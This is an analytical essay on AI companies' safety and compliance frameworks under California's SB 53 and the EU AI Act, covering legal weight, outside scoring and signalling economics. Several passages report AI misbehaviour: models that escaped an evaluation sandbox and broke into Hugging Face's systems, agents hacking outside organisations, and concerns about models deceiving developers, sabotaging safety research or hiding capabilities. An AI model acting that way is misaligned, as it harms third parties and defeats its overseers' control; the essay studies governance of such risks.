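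OpenAI treats manipulation differently in its own safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. When OpenAI issued that version, Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. Manipulation returned a year later in the compliance document, most likely because it is on the EU's list.

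The second and third weapons tiers in OpenAI's compliance framework repeat almost exactly the "High" and "Critical" thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework*, as quoted by METR. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. The compliance framework omits these requirements. It has only the general rule about acceptable risk and a promise to tailor safeguards to a model's capability "as appropriate", so an official who read only this document would not know what OpenAI must do at each tier.

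### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic published its *Frontier Compliance Framework* on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic described a structure much like the one OpenAI later used, with capability tiers for each risk, safeguards, protection of model weights and an incident response process. The risks were cyberattacks, CBRN threats, and sabotage or loss of control by AI systems. By July 2026, Anthropic (2026) had added harmful manipulation, so both companies' compliance frameworks now cover the same four broad areas.

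Zhu found a changelog for Anthropic's compliance framework that describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. It lists individual changes, which is better than a general announcement, but readers can't check them because Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier texts from the website that hosts the framework. By contrast, Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison for every revision of its voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since version 2.2. Outsiders can therefore audit changes to the voluntary policy more easily than changes to the document Anthropic wrote for the law.

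Anthropic also has a web page that is closer to an ordinary crosswalk. It describes the company's practices by theme and ends each passage with a list of "Related Commitments", such as the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and the commitments that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The lists don't cite clauses or explain how a practice meets a commitment. One passage covers nine techniques that Anthropic "may employ" to assess risk, then names four sets of commitments. Anthropic presents the page as an account of how it is "meeting and working towards" its commitments, but the lists don't separate those it has met from those it is still working on.

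Anthropic reports that it is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard that also informs OpenAI's approach. This item is better supported than the other eight because certification means an outside body has examined Anthropic's management system.

### xAI and Meta

xAI, which develops the Grok models, uses one document as both its safety framework and its compliance framework. The version of 30 December 2025 contains an unusually direct claim, that the framework "complies with" SB 53. It also contains two numbers. Before releasing a model, xAI required it to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The second limit was very generous, since a model could lie 49% of the time and pass. But anyone who could run MASK on the model could check it.

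In June 2026, xAI (2026) replaced this text with one that follows the EU Code much more closely. xAI added harmful manipulation and promised a full risk assessment at least once a year. It also promised a written security goal that names the attackers it must defend against, including state-sponsored ones, a detail missing from OpenAI's entry on model weights. xAI removed both numerical limits. It now writes that "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but it defines no tiers for any category.

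The same sentence appears in OpenAI's framework, which came out a month earlier and defines tiers for three of its four categories. The preceding sentence, on how the company weighs remaining risk, is also identical, and both companies describe their internal governance in nearly the same words. This doesn't prove that xAI copied OpenAI, because law firms and industry groups circulate model wording. Sharing text can also be sensible. METR (2025) wrote an example framework based mainly on the Code and released it into the public domain. xAI's sentence is a problem because it refers to something the document doesn't contain. A crosswalk that matched headings or phrases would pair it with the Code's clause on risk tiers, and would probably rate the new version above the old one, even though the old one had limits that an outsider could test.

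Meta also has a single framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, but the company declined to sign the Code. It organises the framework around catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them, rather than the headings of a law. The framework covers chemical and biological threats, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta called it "significantly updated and more rigorous" in its April announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

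Meta's framework is specific in some respects. Meta names the officials who assign a risk level to each model and decide on its release, and it promises a public report for each open or closed release with the test results and the reasons for the decision. Other passages give the company more discretion, such as its commitment to assess the risks of using its models internally and give authorities a summary "as appropriate".

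In the previous version, which METR quotes, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development" and take the measures listed in a table. The new version of that sentence still refers to the table but omits the words about stopping. The measures may still include a halt, so this edit alone doesn't show that Meta has abandoned the promise. Because such an edit is easy to miss, a list of changes is more useful to readers than a statement that the new version is more rigorous.

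### Why keep two documents?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they separate their compliance frameworks from their safety frameworks because the law covers certain models and risks, while the company's own concerns may be broader or different. OpenAI explains that its *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently from the statutes and does not depend on their computing thresholds. In its announcement, OpenAI called that framework the "foundation" of its approach and described the compliance document as applying the framework's relevant parts to specific legal duties. Anthropic describes the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as its view of best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

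Legal risk probably matters as much. California can fine a company for violating its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to put into the binding document only what it is sure it can do. If that were its only document, the company's more ambitious goals might disappear from public view. A second, voluntary document lets it publish goals it might miss, and outsiders can still criticise it for missing them.

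A voluntary policy is also easier to revise as the technology changes. METR's *Published company policies* lists versions 3.0 to 3.3 of Anthropic's policy between February and May 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. But Anthropic's compliance framework went through four versions in about eight months, so keeping it separate from the voluntary policy hasn't made it especially stable.

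The main argument against having two documents is that a company can make its most demanding promises only in the one the law doesn't enforce. OpenAI's tiers are a clear example, because the definitions appear in both documents but the specific consequences appear only in the voluntary one.

The first version of Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. When Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later it released version 3.0 of the RSP, which Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes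 as a "walk-back on pause commitments".

Anthropic chose to disclose the change by publishing a marked-up comparison of the two versions. It had designated a different document as its framework under SB 53, so the law's requirement to justify material changes apparently did not apply to the policy that contained the pause commitment.

Having two documents also makes it harder to work out what a company covers. The thresholds in Anthropic's voluntary policy concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and the automation of research. Its compliance framework also covers cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological threats and manipulation, but Anthropic's summary of it doesn't mention automated research. A customer who read only one would get an incomplete picture. Readers of OpenAI's compliance framework have a similar problem, because they have to turn to an appendix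 of the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who approves a release.

Keeping the compliance framework separate from the voluntary policy is defensible, on balance, if the framework is complete by itself. It would need to state what the company will do at each tier, who decides, and how an outsider could tell if the company had not done it. The voluntary policy could then add to those commitments. OpenAI's framework does not yet meet that standard, and neither does xAI's single document, so combining the framework and policy in one document does not guarantee a better result.

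### How outsiders score the same documents

A close match between these frameworks and SB 53 is weak evidence of good safety practice, because the law partly described what the companies already did. CSIS found that the more demanding state bills on advanced AI failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. Anthropic similarly described SB 53 as formalising practices that responsible developers already followed. Comparing the frameworks with practice in other dangerous industries is a harder test.

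In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria each. They supported each of the 780 scores with quotations, an explanation and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted every peer's best practice would score 54%, a figure calculated by taking the highest score any company achieved on each criterion.

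The shortfall was not the same everywhere:

| Area | Median score | Score with every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Governance is the area where companies could improve most just by copying each other. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because other industries have already worked out how to organise risk officers, audits and board oversight, whereas some methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI don't exist yet. The low governance scores are therefore harder to excuse. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Most also scored near zero on looking for previously unidentified risks. A company has little reason to look for these if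 its framework is built around a statute's list of risks.

The study scores written commitments, so a company that ignored an excellent policy would still score well. It also assesses whether a commitment is present more than how good it is. The scores reflect what companies had promised by late 2025. Since then, Anthropic and Meta have rewritten their frameworks, xAI has replaced its own, and OpenAI has added the compliance framework, so the scores are not current ratings.

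METR made a simpler comparison, checking only whether each policy contains a given element. It found that all twelve policies included safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a process for updates. Nine included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. Only seven addressed how to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, without which a dangerous model could appear safe. METR prints the companies' words beside clauses of the Code and SB 53 so readers can judge how well they match.

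METR's counts don't distinguish between strong and weak wording. METR includes xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds, though the passage it quotes refers to thresholds that xAI "may utilize". On its index of company policies, METR warns that listing a document is not an endorsement of its substance.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) also records what is missing. Its tables put the Code's measures in rows and the companies in columns, so every cell needs an entry even when a company has nothing to put there. Three Chinese developers have cells that read "No safety framework publicly found". In the companies' own documents, readers usually have to notice omissions for themselves.

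The institute also asks a panel of experts to grade the companies. In the July 2026 index, which used evidence up to 3 June, the panel gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. The institute found that companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these had "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. xAI's grade predates the June revision of its framework.

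The institute, like Stelling and colleagues, divides its assessment into identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. Both rank Anthropic first, but one gives it a B- and the other 34%. Changes to the policy between the two assessments may explain some of the difference, but most of it probably arises because one scale is more demanding than the other. The written reasons are more useful than the grades, because a company can act on them and a reader can check whether it did.

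In the governance row of its 2025 table, the institute noted that Meta left release decisions to a "leadership team" without making clear who would be on it, and that xAI's framework identified no oversight body. The next version of Meta's framework named the company's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk, though there is no evidence that the criticism prompted the change. xAI's June 2026 framework has a "Governance" section that mentions legal and compliance reviews but still identifies no oversight body.

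## What legal weight a company's own mapping carries

Publishing a crosswalk may have no legal effect on a company, or it may create duties that a state can enforce with fines. Much more rarely, a match between the company's practices and a recognised standard protects it. The table lists the possible effects from weakest to strongest.

| Legal effect | Example | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
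| None | A voluntary web page that lists related standards | Nobody, unless the page is misleading |
| Disclosure duty | SB 53's duty to describe how a developer approaches standards | The state must show that the description is missing or inadequate |
| Enforceable promise | SB 53's duty to comply with the published framework | The state must show what the framework promised and that the developer didn't do it |
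| Defence in court | Texas's protection for companies that follow NIST's guidance | The company must show that it followed the guidance and met the other conditions |
| Presumption of conformity | Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act | The company shows that it meets the standard, and the authority must then disprove compliance with the law |

Only the last two effects protect the company, and they depend on standards that a legislature or regulator has recognised. A company's opinion that its policy matches a law doesn't shift the burden of proof.

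A crosswalk with no official role can still cause legal trouble. Anthropic's page of "Related Commitments", for example, is voluntary, but California's ban on false statements could apply if the page misdescribed how the company manages catastrophic risk, because the ban isn't limited to legally required documents.

### What California requires developers to describe

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) doesn't mention crosswalks. Its closest provision requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices. This is the first of ten topics the framework must cover. The Governor's summary is slightly stronger than the statute because it refers to how a developer has incorporated them. The law names no standard and doesn't require a developer to adopt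 one.

The statute sets no minimum level of detail, so OpenAI's statement that its approach is "informed by" ISO 42001 and NIST's framework might be enough. The Attorney General could argue that naming two documents doesn't describe an approach to either of them, which seems to me the better reading.

A crosswalk is most useful for a duty of this kind, where the law requires only a description, because a row that points to the right passage comes close to showing compliance. If one of the ten topics is missing, the state can fine the developer for failing to publish "a compliant document".

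SB 53 also requires a report on each new or substantially modified model. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. It can include this summary in the model's system card, the document that companies usually publish with a release. These reports are more useful than a crosswalk for checking conduct, because readers can compare a company's general promises with what it says it did for a particular model.

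### Which promises California can enforce

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, which turns the company's description of its own practices into a set of duties. If OpenAI promises in its framework to require multi-party approval for access to model weights, it must do so, even though SB 53 does not mention multi-party approval.

To win a case, the Attorney General would have to show what the framework promised and that the developer didn't do it. Both can be difficult. Discretionary commitments give the state nothing to enforce, and if a promise concerns "acceptable" risk, the state would first have to establish what the developer considered acceptable.

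The company holds most of the evidence. SB 53 provides for no routine inspections, but some of its provisions preserve evidence or help it reach the state. Developers can't retaliate against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a violation to the Attorney General with reasonable cause. A developer that redacts a published document, for instance to protect trade secrets, must keep the full version for five years. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months.

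Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, so a customer or watchdog group that finds a broken promise can only complain. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. The total could be higher if a court counted several violations, but the statute doesn't explain how to count them. One release without a required safeguard might be a single violation, or a separate violation for each commitment the company broke.

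Under the ban on false statements, no developer of a frontier model may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such a statement about whether they have implemented or complied with their own frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim would not be exempt.

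These rules apply differently to different parts of a crosswalk row. "We encrypt unreleased weights" is a factual claim about managing risk, so the ban clearly covers it if it is false. It is less clear whether the ban covers "Our framework complies with SB 53", which is roughly what xAI wrote in December 2025, because the second part of the ban concerns compliance with the framework, not with the statute. A court might still treat the claim as a misleading statement about risk management, but the company could answer that the claim was a reasonable opinion about what a new law means.

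The ban also narrows the legal difference between a company's compliance framework and its voluntary policy. A company can openly withdraw a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, but it can't falsely claim to be keeping that promise if the claim concerns catastrophic risk.

### When a federal rule can stand in for California's

SB 53 lets a developer comply with a California duty by following a federal rule only for the reporting of critical safety incidents. This is narrower than the phrase "equivalent federal standard" suggests. A developer can't use it to avoid publishing a framework or complying with one.

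Before a developer can use federal rules to meet the reporting requirements of California's SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services must adopt a regulation designating the federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal document's reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The developer must then declare to the office that it intends to follow the designated document. After that, California treats the developer as complying with the state's reporting requirements to the extent that it meets the federal ones. If the developer fails to meet the federal requirements, it also violates SB 53.

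The developer declares which text it will follow, but a public office does the mapping. The office decides whether the two texts are equivalent and must revoke the designation if they no longer are. The developer still has to follow the text it chooses.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a dispute arose over whether OpenAI had kept a promise in its safety framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported an allegation by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, about the February release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under the company's *Preparedness Framework*.

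The Midas Project argued that this level triggered a requirement for safeguards against misalignment, in case a model acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its true capabilities. The group said that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release, and had therefore broken a commitment that SB 53 made legally binding.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the Midas Project had misread it. In the model's safety report, OpenAI had explained that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on its tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI also acknowledged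 that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on tests it considered reasonable proxies.

Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

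The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. The allegation therefore left open the main legal question of what happens when a company and its critics read the company's own framework differently.

SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but a framework is not an ordinary contract, and the Attorney General would have to prove a violation. SB 53 tells courts to construe the act "liberally" to achieve its purposes, but that instruction does not obviously extend to a document written by a company. Ambiguity could therefore protect the company that created it, which would give companies less reason to draft clearly.

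The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith could protect OpenAI from a charge over its public claim to be complying, but not from a charge of failing to comply with the framework. If a court decided that the safeguards were mandatory, OpenAI's sincere belief in another reading might reduce the fine but would not, on the face of the statute, excuse their absence.

In its safety report on one model, OpenAI presented the statement as a clarification of what the framework had always meant. If the statement actually added a new condition, OpenAI should have changed the framework itself and justified the change, as SB 53 requires for material modifications. A reader comparing versions of the framework would not have found a condition that appeared only in that report.

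I find the critics' point about timing their most persuasive. OpenAI wrote the framework, decided the model had reached High, and then explained the extra condition in the document announcing the release. Outsiders couldn't easily tell an honest clarification from a convenient one. The argument about autonomy is more balanced. Topping a benchmark doesn't show that a model can work independently for long periods, but OpenAI admitted it couldn't measure this definitively, which is a reason for caution.

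The same dispute would be harder to bring now, because OpenAI's framework under SB 53 is the later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which promises safeguards "as appropriate". That wording would give the Attorney General much less to enforce.

### The incident that California's reporting rule missed

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools, during an internal evaluation. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. But KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

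The conclusion is probably right, but one of the reasons that KQED gives is too broad. Its article says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute defines four types of incident, and only one has an exception for evaluations:

| Type of critical safety incident | Did the July incident qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, alters or removes model weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results | No known death or injury |
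| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No known harm near the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no known death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | Unclear |

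The first three types exclude the incident because of its consequences. An identical breach outside an evaluation would not have met those definitions either.

Only the fourth leaves real doubt. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exception might not apply. But the state would also need evidence that the models had used deception against OpenAI and that their behaviour showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. The public account describes hacking more clearly than deception, so a duty to report seems unlikely on the known facts.

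OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED. Even a formal report to California might not have informed the public, because the statute exempts incident reports from public-records requests. From 2027, the state will publish each year only anonymised, aggregated information about the reports.

The gap shows what a complete crosswalk can miss. SB 53 requires a framework to cover how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. OpenAI could address that topic fully, follow every step in its procedure and still have no duty to report that its models had broken into another company.

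Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that OpenAI asked the next month for SB 53 to be broadened to require monitoring during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems. OpenAI had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, argued that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but accepted that the measures might be necessary.

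New York's RAISE Act will shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A shorter deadline helps only with incidents that meet the law's definition, so a crosswalk between the two states' laws should compare the definitions as well as the deadlines.

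### Defences for following a standard

A statute can give a company a defence for following a standard. The state first shows that the company broke the law, and the company then tries to show that it qualifies for the defence.

Texas has such a provision in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act bans certain harmful uses of AI, such as systems intended to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or with another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk.

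A crosswalk could help the company organise its evidence, but it wouldn't prove the defence. The company would need records showing that it carried out the practices in the NIST profile and that its own review found the problem. NIST issues no certificate for its AI framework that could settle the matter. The word "substantially" also leaves room for argument, because two sides could agree on every row of a crosswalk and still disagree about whether the company had done enough of what the rows describe.

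An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might be useful in Texas, because the standard is an internationally recognised framework. But the company would still have to show how it discovered the violation.

Colorado's 2024 AI statute offered a similar defence and named both NIST's AI framework and ISO/IEC 42001. To use it, a company had to discover and cure the violation, for example after internal review or adversarial testing, and otherwise comply with one of the named frameworks or an equivalent. Colorado has since replaced that statute, so a company can't assume that a crosswalk written for the old defence will help it under the new law.

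SB 53 has no comparable defence. A developer that follows ISO/IEC 42001 perfectly but breaks a promise in its framework still violates the statute.

### Does signing the EU Code create a presumption?

A presumption of conformity is stronger than a defence because it applies before anyone has shown a violation. If a company meets the relevant standard, authorities must presume that it meets the matching legal requirements. According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden to public authorities, who have to disprove conformity.

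A law firm's article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, says that adhering to the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* should bring "a presumption of compliance" with the obligations it covers. But the Code itself, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and other experts, states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the AI Act.

The answer comes from the Act, because that sentence alone doesn't settle the question. A presumption of conformity isn't conclusive evidence either, since an authority can rebut it.

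*Article 40* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) grants a presumption of conformity to models that conform to harmonised standards listed in the EU's Official Journal. It doesn't mention codes of practice. *Article 53* (European Commission) says providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, but it grants the presumption of conformity only for harmonised standards.

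Article 55 contains the additional duties for models with systemic risk. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) cites Articles 53 and 55 for the point that compliance with harmonised standards grants a presumption of conformity, "as opposed to adherence to a code of practice".

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*, the Commission also assesses whether a code adequately covers the Act's obligations, and it may formally approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU. Either power could be mistaken for a presumption of conformity. In an adequacy assessment, the Commission judges the code's text, not any company that signs it. Formal approval would make the code more authoritative, but the article attaches no presumption to it.

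Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but authorities don't have to presume that the company complies. The Mondaq article is wrong on this point.

The difference would matter if the AI Office doubted a company's tests for cyberattack capabilities. Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect "the state of the art", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. If a listed harmonised standard specified how to run such tests, a company that had followed it could rely on the presumption of conformity, and the AI Office would have to prove that the tests still fell short of the Act. A company that had followed the Code could offer that as good evidence, but the AI Office could still ask it to explain why its tests were adequate.

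No developer can currently use the stronger option, complying with a harmonised standard, for its general-purpose models. The European Commission says the standards now in development focus on high-risk AI systems, a different part of the Act. Once the Commission lists one of these standards, the annex that maps it to the Act will be a crosswalk with legal weight, because the presumption of conformity applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. Standards bodies write that annex, so it is not self-declared.

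### What signatories get instead

The Code still gives signatories practical advantages. Besides focusing enforcement on their adherence to the Code, the Commission expects to send them fewer requests for information than other providers. If it fines a signatory, Article 101 requires it to take the company's commitments under the Code into account. In its earlier guidelines, the Commission said only that it "may" treat implemented commitments as a mitigating factor.

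A developer that opts out of a chapter loses these advantages for the duties that chapter covers, and has to show compliance by other, more difficult means. xAI, for example, has to do this for the transparency and copyright duties.

A signatory's public summary also has limited influence on the AI Office, because the Code gives the office unredacted access to the full framework within five business days after the company confirms it.

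Companies that don't sign the Code have a stronger reason to prepare a crosswalk. The European Commission expects them to explain how their measures ensure compliance, and suggests a "gap analysis" comparing those measures with the Code, which is effectively a self-declared crosswalk. Meta, which declined to sign, could use one to show where its practices achieve the same result and where they differ.

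Article 53 leaves the Commission to assess whether a company's alternative measures are adequate, so the company's gap analysis is only a starting point. The Commission proposes to compare those measures with the Code, which makes the Code a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. They can still comply in another way, but they will probably have to explain each important difference.

If a company submits its crosswalk in reply to a formal request, Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the company for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A crosswalk that leaves out a gap could therefore be a violation even if the underlying safety practice turned out to be lawful.

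The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the infringement was intentional or negligent, so even a company with no presumption in its favour isn't automatically liable.

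### EU enforcement since August 2026

For the first year of the duties, the AI Office promised not to treat signatories as violating the Act if they hadn't yet implemented every commitment. This leniency ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, require corrective measures and impose fines. The office has modest capacity to use these powers. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff.

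The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* as more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. According to Mätzler, the office now expects companies to have drafted their documentation and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could bring in evidence that no company would put in its own crosswalk.

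Fines will probably take longer. The Act requires the Commission to adopt detailed procedures for them, and Rijo (2026) reported in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that these were still in draft in October. Under the draft, the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

The Hugging Face incident has become an early test of these powers. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). One open question was whether the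 Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

The EU's reporting rule may be broader than California's. The European Commission's guidelines interpret "serious incident" to include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including cyberattacks, whether or not they injure anyone. A company whose crosswalk paired this term with SB 53's "critical safety incident" could therefore miss a report it owed in Europe if it used California's definition for both. The pairing would look reasonable because both terms concern emergencies that a developer must report.

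## When a compliance claim tells the reader anything

A customer usually has to decide how much of a crosswalk to believe before any regulator has examined it. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, mostly for job applicants and sellers of goods. Suppose that a careful company does what its crosswalk claims and a careless one doesn't. The crosswalk is evidence only if careful companies are more likely than careless ones to publish it.

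In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked when an employer can learn about applicants' ability from something they chose to acquire, such as education. In his example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, and the employer can't tell them apart before hiring. Education adds nothing to anyone's output, but reaching level y costs the less productive workers y in money and effort, and the others y/2.

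Suppose the employer pays 2 to everyone who reaches a required level, y*, and 1 to everyone else, so the credential adds 1 to a worker's wage. Reaching that level costs less productive workers y* and more productive workers y*/2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, because only the more productive workers gain more than they spend.

Writing a crosswalk, by contrast, costs a careful company about as much as a careless one. Both have to pay lawyers and engineers to match the passages, and the careless company may even save money by not checking whether its rows are true.

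Spence also described how a credential can persist without distinguishing more productive workers from less productive ones. If 70% of workers are worth 1 to an employer, the rest are worth 2, and everyone has the credential, the employer pays the average, 1.3. If the employer also assumes that anyone without the credential is worth only 1, all workers will acquire it as long as it costs them less than 0.3. The employer never meets an applicant without it, so nothing corrects the assumption. A purchasing department that demands a crosswalk from every AI supplier could end up in the same position, with a requirement that persists even though it doesn't help the department tell suppliers apart.

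Something similar happened in 2023, when 15 leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* describes eight commitments, on subjects from the security of model weights to research on societal risks. Signing may have distinguished these companies from those that stayed out, but it couldn't show which signatories would keep their word.

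### Statements that cost nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it carries no expense or penalty and the receiver can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's. In the model, the sender reveals only the range in which the truth lies.

*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives an example in which a sender knows whether the truth is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 and reports to a receiver. The receiver wants to estimate the truth correctly, while the sender wants the estimate to be 3/16 too high. If the receiver believed exact reports, a sender who knew the truth was 0 would report 1/4, which is closer to the estimate the sender wants. Exact reports therefore can't be trusted, but a report that the truth is in the upper or lower half sometimes can be, depending on how likely each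 value is.

This partial honesty requires some overlap of interests. Wolitzky notes that no message conveys anything if the receiver has two choices and the sender always prefers the same one. A company that wants every customer to buy and every regulator to take no action is close to this case.

Admissions of gaps are easier to believe than claims of compliance, because a careless company gains little by inventing a gap. Without other evidence, OpenAI's statement that it has no risk tiers for manipulation is more credible than its statement that its other thresholds are measurable. But a company could admit to a minor gap to make the rest of its document look honest.

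Comparisons can be informative too. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't mind which good it is, so the buyer can believe a statement about which is better, and that statement raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. An AI company might likewise be believed if it ranked its own safeguards from strongest to weakest, unless its readers cared much more about one safeguard than the others. Few crosswalks rank safeguards this way, since they typically present every row as a match.

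### How much checking deters a false claim

Penalties can turn a crosswalk into a useful signal, because a careless company has more reason to fear them. Let B be the value of being believed, c the cost of writing the crosswalk, q the probability that someone catches a false claim and F the penalty. A careless company expects to gain:

B − c − qF

If B = 10, c = 1 and F = 30, the company expects to gain 6 when the chance of detection is 10%, so it publishes. It breaks even at 30% and expects to lose 6 at 50%. A careful company gains 9 whatever the chance of detection, provided that the checks make no mistakes.

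The size of the penalty determines how much checking deters a careless company:

| Penalty (F) | Chance of detection needed to deter a false claim |
|---|---|
| 5 | No chance is high enough |
| 15 | Above 60% |
| 30 | Above 30% |
| 90 | Above 10% |

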